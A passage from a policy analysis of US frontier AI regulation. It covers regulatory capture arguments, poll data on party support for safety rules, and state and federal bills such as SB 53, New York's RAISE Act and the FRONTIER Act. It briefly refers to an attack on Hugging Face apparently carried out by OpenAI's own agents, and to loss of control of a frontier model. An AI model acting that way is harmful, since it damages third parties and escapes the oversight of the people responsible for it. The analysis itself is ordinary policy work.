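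A defender of the theory could reply that large companies accept exemptions for small ones to get a law passed. Stigler noticed that small companies do better in politics than in the market. Under the 1959 oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". A sincere company would say this, and so would a careful lobbyist. But if supporting an exemption and opposing it both count as signs of capture, companies' positions on exemptions can't be evidence for or against the theory.

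The better reply is that a rule can help a company by costing its large rivals more than it costs the company itself. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a rule costs little for a company that already complies and more for one that doesn't. Anthropic might therefore gain from a law even if it had no effect on start-ups. However, SB 53's costs are tiny for companies of this size, so any advantage is probably small.

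Audits and export controls could do more to protect large companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that an audit costs a large company and a start-up about the same, whereas legal liability grows with the harm a product does. It treats it as significant that Amodei's September essay asks for audits and doesn't mention liability. Exempting small companies would remove most of the audit problem. Liability favors start-ups with few assets, because it deters them less than it deters large companies. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) adds that Anthropic has lobbied against selling advanced chips to China, whose companies make many of the open models that compete with Anthropic's. He is right that Anthropic stands to gain, though Amodei says it has also given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

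A company's position on two more California bills could help show whether it is acting out of self-interest. An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models voluntarily and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. The largest companies have the most to lose in court, so a company that backed this defence but fought mandatory duties would look self-interested. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would have to register with the state. Townhall notes that some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups, and Sacks considers METR too close to the company to judge it fairly. Investors who sincerely feared AI might fund both the company and the groups, so the connection doesn't prove a conspiracy, but it is a good reason for the law to set rules on auditors' independence. A developer hoping to choose a friendly auditor would be likely to oppose such rules.

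In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The company had already asked for federal regulation in a 2024 letter, so the new part was its support for a legal duty. The Hugging Face attack may have persuaded the company's leaders, or they may have decided that regulation was coming anyway and preferred one law to several. Under the theory, the call would count as evidence of capture if OpenAI also asked for costly licences that start-ups had to obtain.

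### Capture through weak rules

The opposite charge is that AI companies capture policy by keeping the rules weak. Suppose a developer expects state safety laws to cost it $20 million a year. A federal law that replaced them and cost it $2 million a year would save it $18 million a year. The developer could therefore honestly campaign for regulation while reducing the regulation it faces.

OpenAI's 2024 letter fits this description fairly well. OpenAI wanted Congress, not California, to regulate frontier models, but none of the three federal bills it said it supported would have imposed a safety duty on developers. One would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, another would have given researchers access to computing power, and the third would have paid for AI education. The letter also praised voluntary commitments OpenAI had already made. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't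 criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

A company that wanted to avoid duties would benefit even more from preemption that replaced state laws with no federal rules. Congress considered such a measure in 2025, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Anthropic opposed it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry-funded Leading the Future network, which favours preemption, also campaigns against legislators who push for tougher rules. Opponents of SB 53 had already won lower fines and the removal of its audits.

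Voluntary agreements, such as the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, can serve the same purpose if they lead legislators to think a law is unnecessary. Companies can also easily abandon them. Wilcox criticises Anthropic for revising its earlier safety commitments as it grew, which is a reason to want a law as well as to distrust Anthropic.

Companies may ask for federal rules for reasons other than escaping regulation. OpenAI correctly argued that federal agencies know far more than California's about biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also prefers a national standard, and small companies would benefit most from having only one law to read. The charge of capture through weak rules also applies to Anthropic's accusers Sacks and Andreessen, who are investors and might profit from light regulation.

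The evidence up to 2025 better supports the charge that large AI companies capture regulation by keeping rules weak than the charge that they want strict rules to keep out competitors. Most large developers opposed binding bills or tried to soften them, and the laws that passed exempt small companies from the main duties. Anthropic, the main exception among large developers, asked for those exemptions. The 2026 proposals could change this assessment, because pre-release testing or mandatory audits could burden newcomers much more than SB 53 does.

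### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence is what companies ask for when they have something to lose by asking. The amendments their lobbyists send to legislators are much more informative than their public calls for regulation, which are weak evidence.

| What a company might do | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Lobby to lower a revenue threshold or remove an exemption for small companies | It wants to keep competitors out |
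| Support licences but oppose deadlines for the agency that grants them | It wants to keep competitors out |
| Support a federal law only if it is weaker than the state laws it displaces | It wants to avoid regulation |
| Endorse rules in public while asking legislators to remove the penalties | It wants to avoid regulation |
| Support strict duties on itself, exemptions for start-ups and independent auditors | Neither charge explains its position well |

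Researchers could also measure a law's effects, as Stigler did with trucking licences. They could count how many new companies train frontier models before and after the law takes effect, and check whether small developers wait longer than large ones for audits or approvals. If the number of new developers fell sharply in states or countries with the law but not elsewhere, critics would have a strong case that it protects the largest companies, even if no company had planned that result.

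### Why motives don't settle the question

Andreessen conceded in 2023 that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives". To find out whether closing bars on Sundays reduced drunkenness, someone would have to compare drinking, accidents and violence with and without the law, because the bootleggers' profits aren't evidence either way.

A rule can also both make people safer and favour large companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises this view from Sam Peltzman, the economist who criticised the drug and car safety laws. Established drug companies can afford safety trials more easily than small ones. Congress meant Dodd-Frank's rules to make banks safer, but they also drove many small banks out of business. Legislators then have to decide whether the added safety is worth the lost competition.

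A company's interest sometimes matches the public's. In the earlier example of two competing developers, both gained from a fine for skipping safety work. A developer that asked for the fine would be acting selfishly, but the public would still be better off.

Knowing a company's interests helps legislators decide which claims to check. If a large developer says a test is cheap, they should ask a small developer what it would cost. They should ask for evidence of the cost if an investor in start-ups says it is ruinous. Legislators can also write the law so that large companies gain less from it, by exempting small developers, paying for some of the testing with public money, and letting a model go on sale if the agency hasn't objected by a set deadline.

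## What surveys show about public support

AI safety can be a baseline requirement only if voters in both main parties want it and accept laws that require it. Most polls find that they do. But many poll questions don't mention any tradeoff, and opinion is much more divided when a question mentions falling behind other countries.

### A seven-country experiment

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an online survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, conducted in December 2025. They first asked how far people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". The average answer was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States. People on the left and right gave similar answers.

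Agreeing with a general statement is easy, so they also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features instead of judging one feature at a time. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical rules and picked one from each pair. This is the sample choice from the study:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
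| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they apply | National level | International level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 might want safety, trust governments more than companies, or prefer national rules, and a single answer can't show which. The experiment therefore combines the features at random, so another person might see safety paired with technology firms. Over many choices, the safety proposals and the innovation proposals have the same mix of other features. If people choose the safety proposals more often, the reason must be the proposals' purpose.

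People chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap was roughly four times as large as the preference for government over company rules, or for international over national ones. However, in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect those choices. By a rough calculation, about 60 per cent of people chose safety when they had to choose between safety and innovation.

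The 60 to 40 split in favour of safety is a clear majority but not a consensus. Air passengers would be unlikely to divide that way on the same question about aircraft. Some of the other 40 per cent may have answered carelessly, since 39 per cent of respondents failed a test of whether they had read a question properly. People also picked the proposal that came first 55.8 per cent of the time. Neither problem explains the preference for safety, because each purpose appeared first equally often, and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the test.

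The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weakest in India and China. In China it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072), and the study's supplement classifies India's result the same way. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China may care more about the growth that technology brings.

The study also compared elites, defined as people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of these. Elites' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over company rules was 8.6 points stronger. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result on safety holds, legislators and their advisers, who are mostly elites themselves, may underestimate how much voters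 care about safety.

All the choices concerned AI in workplaces, policing or war, so they are evidence of public support for safety in the broad sense, but only weak evidence of support for rules on frontier developers.

The finding on ideology is also limited because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the role of government, and didn't use party. A person can hold moderate economic views and still follow a party closely. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (*Understanding support for AI regulation*, 2025) instead used voting intention from a 2023 German survey of 1,506 people. They found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate.

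### American polls by party

Polls that record party find majorities for regulation among both Democrats and Republicans. In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 58 per cent of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, who report these results, describe the parties as "of one mind" because party made no significant difference once they had accounted for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But party and ideology overlap heavily in the United States, so accounting for ideology can hide part of the 12-point gap between the parties.

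The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, which is fairer than asking people to agree with a single statement. Sixty-five per cent answered "too little", including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Three more polls give separate figures for each party. In May, Fox News (2026) found that large majorities of voters prioritised protecting the public interest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia in October.

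| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest should have priority | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 points |

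The gap between the parties depends partly on the question. Hardly anyone opposes "the public interest", so the parties nearly agree about it. The Georgia question is the most useful for judging whether voters accept a legal duty, because it offered self-regulation, Speaker Johnson's preferred policy, as an option. Most Republicans in the sample rejected it. There were several hundred of them, so the margin of error for Republicans alone is probably about five points and the majority is real, although it comes from only one state.

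### What people would give up for safety

Supporters of AI rules often say that four in five Americans want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. The figure appears to come from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project. The latter is a think tank that wants American technology to stay ahead of China's, so it had little reason to exaggerate support for slower development.

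A later Quinnipiac University poll, released after the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, found even more support. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report on the results, 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, and 47 per cent wanted to slow it down to allow for that assessment. Another 14 per cent wanted to keep the current pace, and 5 per cent wanted to go faster.

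The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported from its own survey that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of AI. This would be weak evidence by itself, because the institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and sponsors can influence results by choosing the questions. But Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign on AI, found that 77 per cent wanted either a slowdown or a pause, so the institute's figure is probably about right.

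A bigger weakness is that "even if development slows" is a vague drawback. Most people have no idea what they would lose if the next model came out six months later, and many would be glad of the delay. Falling behind another country is easier to picture. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many, especially Trump's voters, wanted to keep a lead over countries such as China.

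In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent of respondents put safety ahead of leading in innovation, and 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least half must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, since a country can compete while requiring safety tests, but they don't show what these people would choose if a rule made the United States lose its lead.

The AP-NORC survey has a similar limit, because respondents could rate every goal as very important. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, with little difference between the parties. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This ranking suggests that human control matters more to most people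 than innovation or competition with China.

A more demanding survey would tell randomly assigned groups about different drawbacks of a safety rule. One group might hear that the rule would delay new medicines by six months, another that it would let China catch up, and a third that it had no drawbacks. The differences in support between the groups would show how willing people are to accept each drawback for the sake of safety.

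Even broad support for a rule may not affect how people vote. Few voters are likely to put AI ahead of prices, health care or immigration when they choose a candidate. Large majorities of Americans have told pollsters for years that they support background checks on all gun buyers, but Congress has not required them, partly because opponents of gun control tend to care more about the issue when they vote. AI rules could also fail to pass if a minority strongly opposed them and the majority only mildly approved.

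### Who should make the rules

People who agree that someone should regulate AI disagree about who. In July 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, reported strong support from both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and a government-designed test for developers. Support for an agency doesn't show that people prefer it to the alternatives, though. When Fox News let voters choose who should oversee AI, no answer came close to a majority:

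| Who should oversee AI | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| The technology industry itself | 28% |
| State governments | 26% |
| Congress | 24% |
| The president | 11% |
| Nobody should regulate it | About 10% |

Self-regulation was the most popular single choice in this poll, but a combined 61 per cent wanted the states, Congress or the president to regulate. Opponents and supporters of federal rules could therefore both cite the poll accurately. The combined figure is the better guide to whether voters accept a legal duty, but it would not help a legislator decide whether a federal law should displace state laws.

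The parties also disagree about working with other countries. In the May poll by Fox News, voters split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries or act independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and about six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act independently. The majority view differs by party, as it does on a typical position issue.

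Many people want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can. A Fox News poll found that 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found similar doubts among Democrats and independents, while Republicans were divided. Opponents of a safety bill may therefore be able to persuade voters by arguing that the government would regulate AI badly, without arguing against safety itself.

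### Whether the parties are moving apart

The best long-running survey series on party differences comes from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards it, who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

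| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

In 2021, Republicans were clearly more worried about AI than Democrats were. Democrats are now the more worried party. The gap is only half as large as it was in 2021, but it will keep growing if both trends continue.

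Most of the change came from the ends of the political spectrum. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties have hardly changed. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has also risen, from 58 per cent in 2024 to 75 per cent now, while the Republican share fell from 70 to 68 per cent.

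Pew's 2026 survey took place in June, before the Hugging Face attack and the September calls for slower development, so it can't show how people reacted to them. A rougher comparison of two other polls suggests that the gap between the parties has since grown from 5 points to 22, mainly because fewer Republicans were worried. In the YouGov (2026) poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC survey of late September, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent.

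That difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a real change in opinion. AP-NORC asked about the development of AI "in the U.S.", which may remind people of competition with China, and that competition matters more to Republicans. The two pollsters also recruit their respondents differently.

Small differences in a survey's answer options can affect its results as much as events do. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share of adults with that view at 63 per cent, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 per cent in September. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, whereas nearly all of AP-NORC's chose a pace. Among those who chose one, 75 per cent said "too quickly" in the Pew survey and 65 per cent did in AP-NORC's. Worry about the pace of AI may have fallen between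 February and September, or people who are unsure may just tend to say "about right" when they have to pick.

The party gap may well have widened since September, but these polls can't establish it. A pollster would need to repeat a question from before September in the same words and compare the two parties' answers again.

### What happens when a party takes sides

Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals had no party labels, but real bills have sponsors, and voters usually hear which leaders support them. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how much a leader's support matters on issues such as taxes and immigration. They told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. On average, Republicans moved towards the position they were told he held, whether it was liberal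 or conservative. People who knew little about politics were among the most easily moved.

Their experiment wasn't about AI, but AI policy seems likely to show the same effect, because it is new and technical and most voters have had little reason to form a firm view. Pew's series fits this explanation, since views changed most among people at the ideological ends, who tend to follow their party's leaders most closely. The timing fits less well, because Republican concern had already fallen by four points in 2024, before Trump returned to office and began opposing AI rules as president. Events such as the spread of chatbots at work may also have affected the parties differently.

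Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51 per cent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. But when AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39 per cent did so, while 23 per cent trusted Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted Republicans more. Similarly, 33 per cent of voters in a spring NBC News poll, reported in The Washington Times (2026), called both parties inadequate on AI policy, and 24 per cent saw little difference between them.

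A valence issue might look like this before either party has a reputation for handling it well. Opinion could also change quickly once party leaders take clear and opposing positions. A version of Barber and Pope's experiment could measure how much it would change. Researchers would describe the same rule, such as a duty to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, to three groups. They would tell one group that Trump supported it, tell another that he opposed it, and not mention him to the third. If about 60 per cent of Republicans backed the rule even after hearing that he opposed it, that would be strong evidence that voters see safety as a baseline. If their support fell to 40 per cent, much of today's agreement would depend on voters not knowing where their leaders stand.

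## What legislators of both parties have voted for

Legislators who vote to regulate an industry may have to defend their votes to donors, party leaders and constituents, unlike people answering a survey. By early December 2026, neither house of Congress had voted on a bill that would make frontier developers publish safety plans, report incidents or accept audits. The Senate's 99–1 vote of July 2025, which supporters of safety rules often cite, was mainly about the powers of the states.

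### The vote against a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had, which could have defeated it.

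In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and joined Democrats in trying to remove the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast. Cruz voted to remove it once he had clearly lost, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

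Senators had many reasons to vote this way. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to losing their states' powers. Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians, and other senators worried about children or about their states' broadband money. A senator who dismissed the risk of an AI catastrophe could have voted with the majority for any of these reasons. No state had a frontier safety law in force at the time, because California didn't enact SB 53 until that September. The vote preserved the states' freedom to pass such laws but placed no requirements on developers.

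Blackburn's later conduct supports this reading. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a bill she proposed in March 2026 that would override state AI laws in return for federal protections for children, creators and conservative speech. She evidently did not object to preemption if it came with enough federal protections.

### Preemption by executive action

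Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republican leaders were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but that attempt failed too.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law. Federal law displaces state law only if Congress passes a statute or an agency uses a power Congress has given it. The order therefore put pressure on the states indirectly. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban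 overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs.

In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Lennett, it called on Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed a new federal agency to regulate AI. States would have kept their general laws on subjects such as fraud and child protection. Most of the framework's protections concern safety in the broad sense, including children's use of AI, scams, energy costs and digital replicas of people.

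The FTC followed on 1 July by voting 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The vote doesn't show bipartisan agreement, because Trump had dismissed the commission's two Democrats in 2025.

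The FTC's theory also fits frontier laws poorly. Colorado's original law concerned discrimination, so complying might have required a company to change a model's answers, whereas a company can publish a safety plan or report an accident without changing any.

### What states have enacted

While Congress and the White House argued over preemption, four states enacted the laws that come up most in the debate. The table also includes a Utah bill that failed.

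| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue test | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours |
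| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Developers of the largest models | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
| Colorado's replacement law (2026) | Businesses whose AI affects important decisions about people | Mainly to notify people |
| Utah's HB 286 (failed in 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning at least $500 million | Publish safety and child protection plans; report incidents within 15 days |

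New York's amended law allows a penalty of $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's maximum, and $3 million for later ones.

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all four states that enacted these laws. In California they hold about three-quarters of the seats in both houses, so they could have passed SB 53 without any Republican votes. In June 2025 New York's senate passed the original RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1. The chamber had only 41 Democrats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for the bill. Republicans in the state assembly were more divided, and the bill passed there by 119 to 22. These votes are some of the best examples of Republicans supporting a frontier safety duty, although the party is in the minority in New York and couldn't have blocked the bill.

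Colorado's AI law shows that a rule can fail to last even when the same party stays in power. The state passed the law in 2024, then postponed it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies on notices. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to EPIC, the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Like the European Union's postponed duties, though, Colorado's law dealt with safety in the wide sense. The frontier laws have so far kept their main requirements, but none has faced a new governing party.

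### A Republican safety bill in Utah

Utah would have been a better test, because Republicans dominate its legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, wrote HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue and required a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that were likely to reach minors.

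A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill then died in the senate, while Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

The letter doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in the party's primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Many local issues could have contributed, so the result doesn't measure support for AI safety. But it suggests that a Republican can sponsor a frontier safety bill, defy the White House over it and still win a primary. Fiefia plans to introduce the bill again in 2027.

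MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists direct pressure on Republicans in Florida as well as Utah among the administration's main tactics against state AI laws. This pressure suggests that some Republican state legislators did not share the White House's view.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bipartisan proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They began with the Great American AI Act, the 269-page June 2026 draft that included three-year preemption. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

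The draft was a compromise between Obernolte and Trahan. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, but the Institute for Law & AI credits him with accepting "genuinely consequential" policies this time. Trahan, who wanted more oversight of AI, accepted preemption.

The two then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. Crowell & Moring reports that it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

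| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Safety plan; yearly audit; registration; regular reports on risks from models used internally |
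| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Counting spending as well as revenue partly closes a gap in SB 53, which places only light duties on a well-funded laboratory with few customers. But a company that spent $5 billion and earned less than $50 million over three years would still be in the lowest tier. Another weakness is that officials could raise the thresholds, but not lower them, without going back to Congress. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only a new law could bring those models under the Act.

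The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety plan. A developer with an undemanding plan could pass easily, so the bill requires the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for plans. The largest developers would also need an outside assessor to judge whether their precautions were good enough, with a report at least every six months.

The assessor could recommend changes but not stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that this leaves developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The objection is accurate, but giving the assessor a veto would turn the audit into a form of licensing.

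The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes loss of control of a frontier model even if no one is killed or hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the attack once it had good reason to believe its own agents were responsible.

It is less clear whether the bill would have required a report about the warning signs in May and June, because the text doesn't define "loss of control". The reports would be confidential, although state attorneys general could ask to receive them. The public would get only a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2028.

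Penalties could be much larger than under the state laws. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that sent a required report 30 days late could owe $30 million.

**Emergency orders.** The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. A first order could last up to 45 days and wouldn't need a full written finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

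The same section of the U.S. House text would also bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to, so the power would depend heavily on who was in office. A Secretary who agreed with Trump that the danger is a hoax would probably never use it, whereas the duties to report incidents and undergo audits would apply under any administration.

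### How preemption divided the sponsors

In the July version, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what AI their own agencies buy. The July version was much narrower than the June draft, which, according to Saxena, would also have covered California's laws on training data and on watermarks for AI-generated content. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft.

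The narrower clause still had two problems. Unlike the June draft, it had no end date. It would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the federal duties would start later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, states would lose their powers that day, but a large developer wouldn't have to publish a federal safety plan or hire an auditor until March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until late August 2027 to write rules for licensing assessors, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. Even if officials issued that licence on the day the rules were ready, the assessments might not begin until August 2028.

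On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version with floor preemption, which would override only weaker state laws. For example, the federal deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident would replace California's 15 days, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. In the July version, the federal deadline would replace both.

Floor preemption is harder to apply when state and federal rules differ in more than one way. A state might allow ten days for a report but require reports on many more kinds of incident. Companies would probably ask the courts to decide whether that law was stronger than the federal one. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

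Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte's hesitation is understandable because he had accepted federal duties in return for a single national standard. If the federal rules were only a minimum, companies would have to meet both those duties and any stricter state law.

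Legislators don't split strictly along party lines over state authority. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, praised its uniform standards in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Fiefia was one of 203 state legislators from 42 states who signed a letter opposing the June draft's preemption provisions. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, rejected federal preemption. It also quotes Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of large technology companies, saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

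Both sides could accept some compromises. Keith reports that Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines if states kept their authority over issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The July bill divides powers in a similar way. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own. Companies might prefer that to a weak federal minimum because they would at least know which rules to expect.

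### Who could stop a dangerous model

Several other federal bills would give the government more power over frontier models than the FRONTIER Act does. They differ mainly in when the government could intervene.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | A temporary order from the Commerce Secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), with support from both parties | A shutdown order from the Homeland Security Secretary when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
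| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | A ban on deploying a model unless the developer takes part in federal testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (D) | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists |

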